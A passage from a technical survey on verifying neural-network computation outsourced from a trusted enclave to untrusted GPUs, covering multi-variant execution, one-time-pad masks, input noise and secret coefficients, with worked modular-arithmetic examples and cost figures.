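Using different implementations can address tampered software that affects several machines. *MVTEE* (Qin and Gu, 2025) uses multi-variant execution, which runs several versions of a program side by side and compares their results. The method assumes that a given flaw or attack affects only one version, while the others crash or give a different answer.

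Qin and Gu split a model at random points into parts of roughly similar size and build several variants of each part. The variants compute the same function but may differ in their operations, channel order, inference runtime or linear algebra library. Each variant runs in its own CPU enclave. A monitor in a separate enclave sends the variants the same input, compares their outputs within a tolerance, and by default continues only if all agree. To avoid waiting for a slow variant, the monitor can instead continue once a majority agrees and check the late result afterwards. Messages between enclaves are encrypted, and Qin and Gu prefer a message pattern that doesn't depend on the data, so that timing reveals nothing.

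The FrameFlip attack flips a bit in OpenBLAS, a widely used linear algebra library, and corrupts the results of models that depend on it. Comparing variants can catch this attack because a variant that uses a different library still gives the correct answer, and the monitor detects the mismatch.

Qin and Gu measured the speed of seven image models, each split into five parts, with three variants of each part they checked. The table compares the split models with the originals.

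| Measurement | One part checked | Three parts checked |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput, one batch at a time | 16–56% lower | 39–64% lower |
| Latency, one batch at a time | 19–129% higher | 64–176% higher |
| Throughput, with several batches in a pipeline | 82–209% higher | between 15% lower and 11% higher |

The gains in the last row come from the pipeline, in which different parts of the model work on different batches at once. The original models had no such pipeline, so the figures don't mean that checking takes no extra time. In a separate test with all five parts checked, pipelined throughput was between 0.2 and 1.0 times the original. The evidence for security is less direct. Qin and Gu reviewed known vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, and listed variants that would resist each type.

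MVTEE can rely on diversity because its variants run in enclaves, where an outsider can't change an output before it is encrypted. On untrusted accelerators, the adversary could let every variant finish correctly and then add the same δ to each output. Diversity doesn't prevent this, because the change is made after the variants have computed their results. It may even help the adversary, because variants that round differently need a larger tolerance when their outputs are compared.

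Reordering the channels is a partial exception. If the enclave knows the order and the adversary doesn't, the same δ affects different outputs after the enclave restores the original order. But an adversary who has the original weights can work out the new order by matching rows of the matrix, and reordering doesn't affect a δ that adds the same number to every output.

### Recomputing inside the enclave

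Repeating the computation inside the enclave exposes even copied modifications, provided they exceed the tolerance. Alpay and Başaran tested a faulty attention computation that had passed every comparison between runs. It differed from a higher-precision reference by 0.22, compared with 0.002 for a correct computation. They used a reduced size for this test because a full-size reference would require too much computation.

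The main objection to recomputing in general is the time it takes. In 2021, Hashemi and colleagues found that a GPU completed a forward pass of VGG16, an image model, 119 times as fast as an SGX enclave. At that ratio, an enclave with nothing else to do could recompute only one pass in 119 without falling behind. The gap depends on the hardware and the task. Ge and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown for training, which would allow the enclave to recompute roughly one step in nine.

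Even at a low checking rate of q = 0.84%, an adversary who alters every call fails a check after 119 calls on average. An adversary who alters one call in a thousand goes undetected for about 119,000 calls, which may be more than enough to do harm. The enclave could detect such adversaries sooner by checking more often, but recomputing is too slow for that.

### Two requirements for repeats on the accelerator

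To keep the repeats on the fast accelerator, the enclave must stop the adversary from copying its earlier modifications. The repeats must therefore be unlinkable. If the adversary can't tell that two requests carry the same input, it can't look up what it did the first time. This requires fresh masks as well as uniform timing, sizes and order.

The enclave must also convert each answer into the final result in a different, secret way, so that the same change δ causes different errors in the original and the repeat. Unlinkable repeats don't guarantee this. If the enclave only adds a mask to the input and later subtracts the mask's effect from the answer, a constant δ remains in both results, so they still match.

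Making a copied modification affect each result differently isn't enough if the adversary can link the repeats. Suppose the enclave sent 3x the first time and 5x the second, and divided the answers by 3 and 5. The adversary could compare the two inputs, find their ratio, and add 3δ to one answer and 5δ to the other. After the division, both results would contain the same error δ.

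## Exact masks for linear layers

An adversary can't recognise a repeated input if the enclave adds fresh random numbers to it each time. When the layer is linear, the enclave can subtract the exact effect of those numbers from the output to recover the true result. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) used this method to hide a user's data from a GPU that was helping an SGX enclave run a neural network. Each mask is a one-time pad, which means it is uniformly random and used only once.

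### Converting real numbers to integers

A uniform mask has to be drawn from a finite set of numbers, because no probability distribution is uniform over all real numbers. The enclave therefore works with integers modulo a prime p, which run from 0 to p − 1 and wrap around like the hours on a clock.

The sum must wrap around because an ordinary sum can reveal x. If x and r both lay between 0 and 100 and the enclave sent their ordinary sum, a message of 200 would reveal that both were 100. The mask would work modulo any whole number, but a prime modulus also allows division by anything except zero, so the integers modulo that prime form a finite field. Some of the stronger checks need this.

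Converting real numbers to integers is called quantisation. Tramèr and Boneh multiply each input and each weight by 2⁸ = 256 and round to the nearest integer. An input of 0.3 becomes 77, and a weight of −0.7 becomes −179, which the enclave writes as p − 179. Their product is −13,783, which gives about −0.2103 when divided by 256². The exact answer is −0.21.

The prime p must be large enough to represent the final result. Tramèr and Boneh use p = 2²⁴ − 3, or about 16.8 million. If the upper half of the range from 0 to p − 1 represents negative numbers, each output has to lie between about −128 and 128 in the original units. A larger output would wrap around to a different number. Partial sums can wrap without affecting the result, as long as the total fits.

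With the Llama matrix, each output is the sum of 4,096 products. If inputs and weights are integers between −127 and 127, the sum could reach 66 million, which requires a larger prime. Saini and colleagues used 2³¹ − 1, about 2.1 billion.

Integers are much better suited to the repeat check than ordinary floating-point numbers because their sum doesn't depend on the order of addition. Batch size, GPU model and atomic additions no longer affect the result, so the enclave can set the tolerance τ to zero. This works only if the accelerator's number format can hold every intermediate value exactly. Single precision holds all integers only up to 2²⁴, and a masked input multiplied by a weight can easily exceed that. Tramèr and Boneh therefore had the GPU use double precision, which is exact for integers up to 2⁵³.

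### Masking and unmasking a product

For a matrix W and an input x of n numbers, the enclave does the first two steps before the request arrives. All arithmetic is modulo p.

1. Draw a mask r of n independent numbers, each uniform between 0 and p − 1.
2. Compute Wr and store it.
3. When x arrives, send x + r to the accelerator.
4. Receive the answer, which should be W(x + r).
5. Subtract Wr. Because W(x + r) = Wx + Wr, an honest answer leaves exactly Wx.
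6. Delete r and Wr. If the enclave repeats the computation, it uses a new pair.

A layer that also adds a constant b needs no extra work, because the accelerator returns W(x + r) + b and subtracting Wr leaves Wx + b (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026, *SpliTEE*).

A small example with p = 101 shows every number. Let

W = [[2, 3], [5, 1]] and x = (4, 7).

The correct result is Wx = (2·4 + 3·7, 5·4 + 1·7) = (29, 27). The enclave sends x twice, under two different masks.

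| | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Mask, r | (60, 88) | (13, 50) |
| Input the accelerator receives, x + r | (64, 95) | (17, 57) |
| Answer it returns, W(x + r) | (9, 11) | (3, 41) |
| Stored effect of the mask, Wr | (81, 85) | (75, 14) |
| Result after subtraction | (29, 27) | (29, 27) |

The first number of the first answer is 2·64 + 3·95 = 413, which is 9 modulo 101. Removing the mask gives 9 − 81 = −72, which is 29 modulo 101. The two requests and their answers look unrelated, but the enclave recovers the same result from each answer.

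### Why two masked copies cannot be linked

Take any input x and any message c that the accelerator might receive. The masked input equals c only if r = c − x. There are pⁿ equally likely masks, and exactly one of them satisfies this, so

P(x + r = c) = P(r = c − x) = 1/pⁿ.

Every input x produces every possible message with the same probability, so the message reveals nothing about x. In the example, (64, 95) could be the masked form of any of the 101² = 10,201 possible inputs. The input would be (0, 0) if the mask were (64, 95), and (50, 50) if the mask were (14, 45).

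The same reasoning covers a pair of requests. If the enclave draws r₁ and r₂ independently, then for any two messages c₁ and c₂

P(x + r₁ = c₁ and x + r₂ = c₂) = 1/p²ⁿ.

Sending two different inputs x and x′ produces any given pair of messages with the same probability as sending x twice. Comparing the messages therefore can't help the adversary decide whether they carry the same input, even if it already knows x and W, as long as it doesn't know the masks. The adversary could still link the requests through their timing, size or order.

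In practice, Tramèr and Boneh generate the masks from a short secret seed with a cryptographic random number generator. These masks aren't perfectly uniform, but telling them apart from uniform ones would take an infeasible amount of computation. The enclave can keep the seed and regenerate r when needed.

The proof fails if the enclave uses a mask twice. The adversary can subtract one message from the other:

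(x + r) − (x′ + r) = x − x′.

This reveals the difference between the two inputs. If the second request is a repeat, the difference is zero and the two messages are identical.

### Why the mask's effect must come from a trusted computation

The previous section described an accelerator that replaces W with another matrix, W′, and so passes every unmasked repeat check. Fresh masks expose this substitution. Let E = W′ − W be the change. After the enclave subtracts the true Wr, it has

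W′(x + r) − Wr = Wx + E(x + r).

The error now depends on the mask. The original and the repeat agree only if E(r₁ − r₂) = 0. At least one row of E has a nonzero entry, and the product of that row with the uniformly random r₁ − r₂ is uniform, so the probability of agreement is at most 1/p. With the prime used in *Slalom*, that is about 1 in 16.8 million.

All of this depends on who computes Wr. If the accelerator supplies it, it can use W′ there as well, and the enclave gets

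W′(x + r) − W′r = W′x

both times. The two results agree and are both wrong. To see this in the example, change the last entry of W from 1 to 2, so that W′ = [[2, 3], [5, 2]].

| | Original | Repeat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer returned, W′(x + r) | (9, 5) | (3, 98) | |
| After subtracting the enclave's own Wr | (29, 21) | (29, 84) | Fails |
| After subtracting the accelerator's W′r | (29, 34) | (29, 34) | **Passes, although both results are wrong** |

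Batan Arachchige and colleagues give another reason to keep this step away from the GPU. The GPU would have to see r, and could then subtract it from x + r to find the input. The enclave could hide r under a second mask s, but it would then need Ws, and computing that on the GPU would expose s in the same way.

The enclave must also use the correct W. If it reads the weights from a disk that the adversary controls, it should check them against a known hash. Otherwise, the adversary could give the same false matrix to both machines. Alternatively, a trusted machine elsewhere, such as the model owner's, can prepare the masks and their effects and send them encrypted.

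Trusted preparation doesn't stop the constant modification described in the previous section. If the accelerator adds 10 to the first number of each answer in the example, the enclave recovers (39, 27) both times.

### Why the enclave must mask every call

Masking only the calls involved in a check would reduce overhead, but it would also reveal which calls those are. Masked numbers spread evenly from 0 to p − 1, while a network's ordinary values mostly cluster around zero, so the adversary can easily tell the two apart.

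If the enclave decides in advance which calls to check and masks only those calls and their repeats, an adversary can answer every masked request honestly and alter all the others without failing a check.

Masking only the repeats is less harmful but still weakens the check. The earlier adversary, who adds the same δ to a random 10% of calls, causes a mismatch in 18% of checks. If the mask reveals which calls are repeats, the adversary can leave them alone and add δ to just the originals, again at a 10% rate, which lowers the mismatch rate to 10%.

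If the original calls are unmasked, the adversary can also read their inputs and choose which to target. It could alter only the one in a thousand that matters to it, and would then risk just one check, with probability q. Masking every call prevents the adversary from selecting inputs by their content, but an adversary who learns the user's prompt some other way may still guess from the timing which requests belong to that prompt.

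The enclave therefore needs a mask for every original call and another for every repeat. Over N calls it uses about (1 + q)N masks, so lowering the checking rate q from 10% to 1% reduces the number of masks by only about 8%.

### What the masks cost

**Preparation.** Computing Wr takes as many multiplications as the layer itself, 58.7 million for the Llama matrix. *TEESlice* (2024) notes that this work has to happen in advance or on a remote machine, and that the enclave can't reuse the result.

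Saini and colleagues tested an SGX enclave that prepares fresh masks while the user waits. For one large matrix in each layer of Llama 3 8B, the enclave needed about 224 MB of memory and more than 70 ms of computation. Over 32 layers, the computation added more than two seconds per token. With a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds, compared with 3.61 seconds when the enclave combined masks from a small stored set, which is unsafe. Their program ran on a single thread, so a better-optimized program would narrow the gap.

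Preparing the masks in advance moves this work to another time but doesn't reduce it. Doing so suits a service that receives requests in bursts, because the enclave can build up a supply during quiet periods. If the service is busy all day, the enclave has to prepare masks as fast as it uses them. At two seconds per token, it could prepare enough for at most 43,200 tokens a day. Preparing many masks together should be faster, since the enclave can read the weights once and apply them to the whole group.

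Training is harder still. Tramèr and Boneh point out that the weights change after every batch, which makes any stored Wr useless.

**Storage.** The enclave can regenerate r from its seed, but it has to store Wr. For the Llama matrix, Wr is 14,336 numbers per token, or 57 KB at four bytes each. The matching matrices in all 32 layers need 1.8 MB per token, or 1.8 GB for 1,000 tokens, and the model's other matrices add to this. Tramèr and Boneh encrypt the stored values and keep them outside the enclave, so the enclave needs either plenty of ordinary memory or a fast disk to load them in time.

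Rounding to integers had little effect on the accuracy of the image models that Tramèr and Boneh tested. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was correct on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

| Model | Original | Quantised |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.0% | 70.6% |
| MobileNet | 70.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet 50 | 76.9% | 76.4% |

Language models seem to be more sensitive. Batan Arachchige and colleagues report that TwinShield, the transformer system described earlier, loses up to 1.9% accuracy. They also adapted *Slalom*'s masks to Llama 3.2 3B and compared its answers with the original model's on 100 prompts, with deliberate randomness turned off. None of the 200-token answers matched exactly, and only 20% of the tokens were the same. The meaning changed much less, with an average similarity score of 93%. Some of the token mismatch is expected, because one different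 word can change everything after it.

The experiment may also overstate the loss from quantisation. It used a prime of about 10.5 million, which is smaller than the largest sum that 8-bit numbers could produce in a model of this width, so some results may have wrapped around. The GPU used single precision in the timing tests, and if it did so in the accuracy tests too, rounding would have added further errors. Repeating the test with a larger prime and exact arithmetic would show how much of the loss comes from quantisation.

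**Arithmetic on the GPU.** Modern GPUs get most of their speed from number formats of 16 bits or fewer, which can't represent masked numbers of this size exactly. The GPU has to use a wider format or split each number into smaller pieces, and both are slower.

The accelerator can't apply a non-linear function to masked data, because in general f(x + r) − f(r) ≠ f(x). Each result therefore has to return to the enclave before the next layer. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) finds that recent systems still keep normalisation and activation functions in the enclave.

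In a Llama model, matrices that take the same input can share one masked copy of it. This leaves four round trips per layer: one for the three matrices that feed the attention step, one for the matrix after it, and two for the rest of the layer. A 32-layer model needs 128 round trips per token, plus one to choose the next token. Masked numbers usually take four bytes instead of two, which doubles the size of each message.

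Adding and removing the masks also takes time. *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2019) measured about 4 ms for every 6 MB in an SGX enclave. VGG16 produces roughly 47 MB of intermediate data per image, so one pass over it would take about 31 ms.

### Later systems that use these masks

Many systems have adopted the mask since 2018, mostly to protect prompts or model weights. *ShadowNet* (2020) adds a mask to the input of each convolution and subtracts the mask's precomputed effect, an approach it describes as in line with *Slalom*. It also scrambles the weights to hide them from the device's owner. Saini and colleagues list SLIP and TransLinkGuard as two more systems that use additive pads to protect model weights. TwinShield uses the same masks for the linear layers of transformers and other methods for attention.

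*Amulet* (2025) scrambles the model's weights once and applies a fresh pad only to the model's own input. The pad prevents users from learning about the weights by choosing inputs carefully. The enclave computes the pad's effect on the first layer in advance.

Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, consider *Slalom*'s preparation resource-intensive but also use masks with precomputed effects. Their published procedure is inconsistent because the preparation stage computes the effect of one global mask, while the later stage draws new random noise for each input. If the system reused the global mask, an original and its repeat would look identical, but if it drew new noise, the stored effect would no longer cancel that noise.

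## Noise on real-valued inputs and non-linear layers

A one-time pad requires a linear layer and integers that wrap around. Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers and have many non-linear steps, so an enclave might add ordinary random noise instead. This noise is usually Gaussian, meaning a list n of independent, normally distributed numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

The enclave can still subtract the noise's effect in a linear layer, but not in a non-linear layer or a whole network. For those, a repeat check has to compare f(x) with f(x + n), or f(x + n₁) with f(x + n₂), and judge whether the two results are close enough.

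### Noise that the enclave can subtract

Batan Arachchige and colleagues send x + n to the GPU and subtract a stored Wn from the result, using floating-point arithmetic throughout. They set the noise scale σ to Δ/ε, where Δ is the largest possible distance between two inputs to the layer and a smaller ε gives more privacy. For a normalised input of d numbers, they prove that Δ is at most 2√d·‖α‖₄. Here α is the list of learned weights that rescale the normalised numbers, and ‖α‖₄ is the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers. For Llama 3.2 3B, which has d = 3,072, the formula would give 825 if all the rescaling weights were 1, so at ε = 1 the noise would be about 800 times as large as a typical input value.

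Noise this large does little harm because the enclave removes it, leaving only rounding error, which grows with the noise. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near 825 are about 0.00006 apart, so the sum x + n loses any finer detail in x. One matrix in each layer takes 8,192 inputs and needed so much noise that the leftover error drastically changed the model's answers, so the group kept that matrix in the enclave. Double precision would have removed the problem but increased the storage and the traffic to the GPU.

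When the noise and its effects were prepared in advance, masking added 8–9% to the running time of the split system on Llama 3.2 3B. An 800-token answer from Qwen3 4B took at most 36 seconds, compared with almost 83 seconds when the model ran entirely inside the enclave. The group doesn't check the GPU's results and assumes that it computes honestly.

DarKnight, a system by Hashemi and colleagues, checks the GPU's results and is the closest published scheme to a repeat check with noisy inputs. It mixes several inputs with noise, and one extra mixture lets the enclave obtain every result twice. The enclave reports an error if the two versions differ by more than the precision of the arithmetic. The method works only for linear layers.

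The noise can also be much larger than the inputs. With input values of at most 1 and noise of σ = 30,000, VGG16's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 64.26% to 64.22%. ResNet152's fell from 72.93% to 70.78%, probably because rounding errors build up over its many layers. The number format limits how large the noise can be. In BF16, neighbouring numbers near 30,000 are 128 apart, so an input value of 1 would usually be lost to rounding.

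More noise makes a substituted matrix W + E easier to detect because, as with exact masks, the original and repeated results differ by E(n₁ − n₂). With σ = 825, changing one row of W by a vector of length 0.001 typically makes that row's output differ by about 1.2 between the two runs, while honest results differ only by rounding error.

### Noise that stays in the result

Subtraction fails for non-linear functions. For example, suppose the activation function is f(v) = max(v, 0), with x = 1 and n = −3. The accelerator returns f(−2) = 0, and f(−3) is also 0, so subtracting gives 0 instead of f(1) = 1. Because the noise has removed the information about x, f(1) can't be recovered from the accelerator's output.

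A few non-linear functions avoid this problem. For example, e^(x + r) = e^x · e^r, so the enclave can recover e^x by dividing by e^r. Exponentials account for most of the computation in softmax, and Xue and colleagues send them to the GPU, keep the additions and divisions in the enclave, and verify the result with a purpose-built check. Batan Arachchige and colleagues object that the hiding in this part of the system is ad hoc and has no security proof.

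There appears to be no published repeat check for general non-linear functions that adds noise to the input and compares the outputs. Whole-network checks such as the one by Comiter and colleagues use thresholds but add no noise. The systems that leave noise in the computation use it for privacy and don't check the results.

*All Rivers Run to the Sea* (Niu, Ali and colleagues) splits the intermediate data of an image model into two parts. A small model in the trusted environment processes the part that carries most of the information. The method adds Gaussian noise to the rest, reduces each number to one bit, and sends the result to a large model on the GPU. The trusted side then adds the two models' outputs. Because the GPU's model is non-linear, the noise stays in its output. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) studies language models whose first layers run on the user's device. It describes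 PriPert, which searches for changes to the data that make the prompt hard to reconstruct but affect the output as little as possible.

### How much noise hides a repeat

Suppose the adversary knows two earlier inputs, a and b, and receives a new request that is one of them plus noise. If both are equally likely, its best strategy is to pick the closer one. Only the noise along the line from a to b matters, and that is a single normal number with standard deviation σ. The adversary makes a mistake when this number carries the request past the midpoint, so

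P(error) = Q(‖a − b‖ / 2σ),

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the inputs and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal number exceeds t. Guessing blindly gives an error of 50%.

The following figures come from this model, not from measurements of a real system. Suppose each input has 4,096 independent coordinates with variance 1. Two unrelated inputs then differ by about √(2 × 4,096) = 90.5. With σ = 0.1, a noisy repeat is only about 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4 from an original sent without noise, or 9.1 from an original with its own noise, so the adversary can almost always match them. To raise the adversary's error rate to 10%, the enclave needs σ = 90.5 / (2 × 1.28), or about 35, which is 35 times the standard deviation of the data.

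The task is harder for an adversary that has stored only noisy versions of the inputs and doesn't know the real ones. It can pick the earlier request that correlates more strongly with the new one. With d coordinates, its probability of error is about Q(√d / √(2(1 + σ²)² + 1)).

| σ | Error if the adversary knows both inputs | Error if it has only noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
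| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 5.9 | about 1 in 100 trillion | 10% |
| 10 | about 3 in a million | 33% |
| 35 | 10% | 49% |
| 100 | 33% | 50% |

Even against the weaker adversary, the noise has to be about six times as large as the data. Real inputs aren't independent or equally spread, but the first formula depends only on the distance between two inputs. Similar inputs that are 9 apart need about a tenth as much noise as inputs that are 90.5 apart, and inputs further apart than 90.5 need more.

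The adversary can also average k versions of the same input with independent noise, which reduces the effective noise to σ/√k. Similarly, if a repeat passes through 32 layers with fresh noise at each and about the same distances in all of them, a 10% error requires σ ≈ 200. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for privacy. Their stated guarantee covers a single operation, because covering every layer and every generated token would require an overwhelming amount of noise.

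### Small noise defeats only an exact lookup

Even tiny noise defeats an adversary that looks up a digest of each input, because changing one bit of the input changes the digest completely. But the adversary can easily switch to a digest that tolerates noise.

For example, the adversary can multiply each input by 256 fixed random vectors and store only the signs of the results, which take 32 bytes. With σ = 0.1 on both requests, about 11 of the 256 signs differ between an original and its repeat, compared with about 128 between unrelated inputs. Computing the signs takes about a million multiplications, under 2% of the work for the Llama matrix, and storing them for a million inputs takes 32 MB. Comiter and colleagues use similar random projections in their check because such projections preserve distances.

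Noise on the input of a whole language model has another weakness, because the adversary can remove it if it is small. Each token of the input text corresponds to one vector in a table the adversary knows, so the adversary can replace each noisy vector with the nearest one in the table, recover the exact text, and go back to using ordinary digests.

Adding the noise after a few layers doesn't necessarily prevent this. *What Does the Server See?* describes an attack that takes data from a later layer, searches for token vectors that would reproduce it, and then rounds them to real tokens. Batan Arachchige and colleagues reconstructed prompts with almost 80% accuracy from unmasked data.

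### The tolerance has to grow with the noise

Noise on the input also moves the output. For small noise,

f(x + n) ≈ f(x) + Jn,

where J is the derivative of f at x, a matrix that gives the effect of each input on each output. If both requests carry noise, honest results differ by about J(n₁ − n₂). For output i, this difference has a standard deviation of √2·σ·‖Jᵢ‖, where Jᵢ is the corresponding row of J.

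For a layer with 14,336 outputs, where every row of J has length 1, the enclave needs a tolerance τ of roughly 7σ to keep false alarms to about 1% of checks. With σ = 0.1, τ is 0.7, and an adversary can usually change any output by 0.35 without failing the check. This is a large change if the outputs are around 1 in size. With σ = 35, τ would be about 245. The approximation no longer holds for a non-linear function with that much noise, but if the outputs are probabilities between 0 and 1, for example, any tolerance above 1 accepts everything.

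*TAO* (2025) sets error limits for each operation in a network, based on how floating-point arithmetic rounds. Noise large enough to hide an input produces differences far larger than these limits.

The enclave could reduce τ by calculating Jn and subtracting it, but in general that takes at least about as much work as computing f, and it leaves an error that grows with σ². The enclave could also test the combined size of all the differences, which would catch small changes spread over thousands of outputs but could still miss a change to a few chosen outputs.

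### Any noise that passes the comparison also reveals the repeat

An enclave could try to avoid the conflict by choosing noise that hides the input but hardly affects the output, as PriPert tries to do. For instance, it could add noise mainly in directions that don't change the output of f.

This can't hide a repeat from an adversary that computes f honestly before altering the result. The adversary can store each honest output and look for an earlier one within τ of the new one. Because the enclave chose τ so that honest results for an original and its repeat almost always fall within τ of each other, the adversary almost always finds the original. It then adds the same δ as before, and the check passes.

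The adversary could be misled only if unrelated inputs also gave outputs within τ of each other, but then the enclave would accept the answer to the wrong input. Removable masks avoid this problem because the raw answers W(x + n₁) and W(x + n₂) look unrelated until the enclave subtracts Wn₁ and Wn₂, which the adversary doesn't know.

### Why a substituted model passes

An adversary that computes the same wrong function g every time passes the plain repeat check and usually passes the noisy one too, even if it can't link the repeats. The enclave compares g(x + n₁) with g(x + n₂), which differ by about K(n₁ − n₂), where K is the derivative of g. If g is no more sensitive to its input than the correct function f is, this difference stays within the tolerance as often as it would for honest results.

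In the extreme case, g returns the same answer to every input. Its outputs always agree exactly, so it passes more reliably than the real model. A copy of the model with weights rounded to four bits should usually pass too, since it responds to small changes much as the original does. An adversary that alters only certain inputs risks being caught when the noise pushes one request over the boundary but not the other, but it can reduce that risk by making the change gradual.

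With a non-linear function, the enclave has no trusted value like Wn to subtract, so the comparison only tests whether the function responds smoothly to small changes.

Noise therefore helps very little in this setting. It stops only an adversary that relies on exact matches. Against an adversary that adds errors at random, the check is weaker than repeating the computation without noise, because the tolerance is larger.

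### What the noise does to accuracy

If the enclave adds noise to every call and can't remove it, every answer becomes less accurate. Adding noise only to the repeats would keep the original answers accurate but, as with exact masks, could reveal which requests were checks.

Niu and colleagues found that their split system was up to 31% more accurate than adding noise directly to all the intermediate data, at the same level of privacy. They did this by sending the GPU only the less informative part of the data.

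Gu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference*, measured the loss of quality for language models. In their system, the user's device compresses the vector for each token and randomly rounds each number to one of a few levels, which has much the same effect as adding Gaussian noise. The server runs the rest of the model. To recover some of the lost quality, the server trains a series of vectors, called a soft prompt, to reduce the effect of the noise and puts them in front of the input.

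The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. A value of 20 is roughly equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A lower μ means more noise.

| μ | Perplexity without the soft prompt | Perplexity with it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,999 | 13.3 |
| 52 | 2,739 | 16.8 |
| 40 | 4,280 | 32.1 |

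The soft prompt helps a great deal, but these noise levels are far too low to hide a repeat. For Gaussian noise, μ is the largest distance between two token vectors divided by σ, so an adversary choosing between the two most distant vectors errs with probability Q(μ/2). At μ = 40, this is less than 1 in 10⁸⁸. Even for vectors a quarter as far apart, the probability is only about 3 in 10 million, and the adversary can compare many tokens in a text. An error rate of 10% for the most distant pair would require μ ≈ 2.6. The lowest μ that Gu and colleagues tested was 20, where perplexity with the soft prompt ranged from 116 to 426, depending on how strongly they compressed the vectors.

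### Noise for privacy and noise for integrity

Despite these results, the noise can still serve its intended purpose, which is to keep the server from reading the prompt. When Gu and colleagues limited an attacker to recovering 2% of the tokens, the semantic similarity between the generated and the expected text was 0.562, compared with 0.773 for the unprotected model. When they allowed 20%, the similarity was 0.783, so the noise did not reduce it.

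An integrity check only works if the attacker can't tell that two requests carry the same input, which is a much stricter condition than being unable to read the input. An attacker who recovers 10% of a 200-token prompt gets about 20 tokens right. That may not be enough to understand the prompt, but if the attacker already has the original text, 20 matching tokens in the right positions will often be enough to identify it.

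Privacy systems also usually assume a server that follows the instructions, so their guarantees place no limit on how it can change the output.

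## Masked repeats with secret coefficients

Masks that the enclave can subtract hide the input and let it detect a substituted matrix, but not a constant error. If the accelerator adds the same vector c to every answer, subtracting Wr leaves the same wrong result, Wx + c, both times. In the earlier example modulo 101, both runs gave (39, 27) instead of (29, 27).

The enclave can prevent this by also multiplying the input by a secret number, so that recovering the result changes c too.

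### Multiplying the input by a secret number

For each request, the enclave takes a fresh mask r whose effect Wr comes from a trusted computation. It also draws a secret coefficient a, uniform between 1 and p − 1. Then it does the following, modulo p:

1. Send ax + r to the accelerator.
2. Receive the answer, which should be W(ax + r) = aWx + Wr.
3. Subtract Wr, which leaves aWx.
4. Divide by a, which leaves Wx.

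If the accelerator adds c to its answer, the enclave gets Wx + c/a. Dividing modulo a prime means multiplying by the divisor's inverse. For example, 3 × 34 = 102, which is 1 modulo 101, so dividing by 3 modulo 101 is the same as multiplying by 34.

| | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, a | 3 | 7 |
| Mask, r | (60, 88) | (13, 50) |
| Input the accelerator receives, ax + r | (72, 8) | (41, 99) |
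| Correct answer | (67, 65) | (76, 1) |
| Answer with 10 added to the first number | (77, 65) | (86, 1) |
| After subtracting Wr | (97, 81) | (11, 88) |
| After dividing by a | (66, 27) | (16, 27) |

The first numbers are now 66 and 16, so the check fails. The same modification of 10 became an error of 37 in the original and 88 in the repeat.

The coefficient doesn't require a wider number format on the accelerator, because masked inputs already range from 0 to p − 1. The product ax may wrap around, as long as the final result Wx fits.

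### Why an altered pair almost never passes

Let the accelerator add c₁ to the first answer and c₂ to the second. It can choose them in any way it likes, using the weights, the real input x and both masked inputs. The enclave recovers Wx + c₁/a₁ and Wx + c₂/a₂, which agree only if

c₂ = (a₂/a₁)·c₁.

If exactly one of the two modifications is zero, this condition never holds. If neither is zero, at most one value of the ratio a₂/a₁ satisfies it, so the adversary has to guess the ratio.

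The masked inputs don't help it guess, because the uniform masks make every pair of messages equally likely whatever the coefficients are. The ratio is therefore equally likely to be any of the p − 1 non-zero numbers. An altered pair passes with probability at most

1/(p − 1).

This soundness error is 1% in the small example, about 1 in 16.8 million with *Slalom*'s prime, and 1 in 2.1 billion with p = 2³¹ − 1. It applies to substituted weights, errors copied from a table, and constant shifts. The checking rate matters again because an adversary who alters an original is caught with probability very close to q.

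The proof also holds if the adversary knows which request is a repeat and which original it repeats, because that knowledge doesn't reveal the ratio. The enclave therefore no longer needs regular time slots or dummy requests to prevent copying. Until the first answer arrives, it must still hide whether it will check that answer.

Only the ratio of the two coefficients matters, so the enclave can set a₁ = 1, which leaves the originals without a coefficient. It could even send the originals unmasked, since the mask on the repeat would still hide a₂. Masking the originals would then only stop the adversary from reading them and choosing which ones to alter.

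### How the secrets can fail

The coefficient needs a large range of possible values. If the enclave chose only a random sign, a = 1 or a = −1, a constant shift would pass half the time. The coefficient also needs to be new for every repeat, or one lucky guess would work for all later checks.

Floating-point coefficients are weaker because the enclave has to accept small differences. Suppose a is uniform between 1 and 2, and the adversary adds the same number c to both answers. A modification of up to twice the tolerance τ always passes, and one of 100τ still passes about 5% of the time.

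Masks that aren't fresh can reveal the ratio. Some systems save time by storing a small set of secret vectors and combining them at random to make each mask, a design that Saini and colleagues call a fundamental security flaw. Their attack works out the limited space in which all the masks lie. An adversary who knows that space can find a vector v whose product with every mask is zero. For an original and its repeat, it then computes

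v·(a₁x + r₁) = a₁(v·x) and v·(a₂x + r₂) = a₂(v·x).

Dividing the second number by the first gives a₂/a₁, unless v·x is zero. The adversary can then scale its second modification to match the first and pass every time.

No paper appears to describe this combination of repeats, masks and secret coefficients, but cryptographers have used the principle since 2008. *Integrity from Algebraic Manipulation Detection in Trusted-Repeater QKD Networks* (2026) describes codes, introduced by Cramer, Dodis and colleagues in 2008, that encode a value so that almost any shift added to it will be detected. *Leakage-resilient Algebraic Manipulation Detection Codes with Optimal Parameters* (Aggarwal, Kazana and Obremski, 2025) explains that the basic codes assume the adversary can't see the encoded value, and studies what happens if part of it leaks. If a fraction κ of the encoded value is the message and a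 fraction ρ leaks, protection requires 2ρ + κ < 1. For example, if the message makes up half of the encoded value, less than a quarter of that value can leak.

### What the repair costs

Multiplying and dividing by a adds little work. For the Llama matrix, it takes about 18,400 multiplications, or 0.03% of the layer's 58.7 million.

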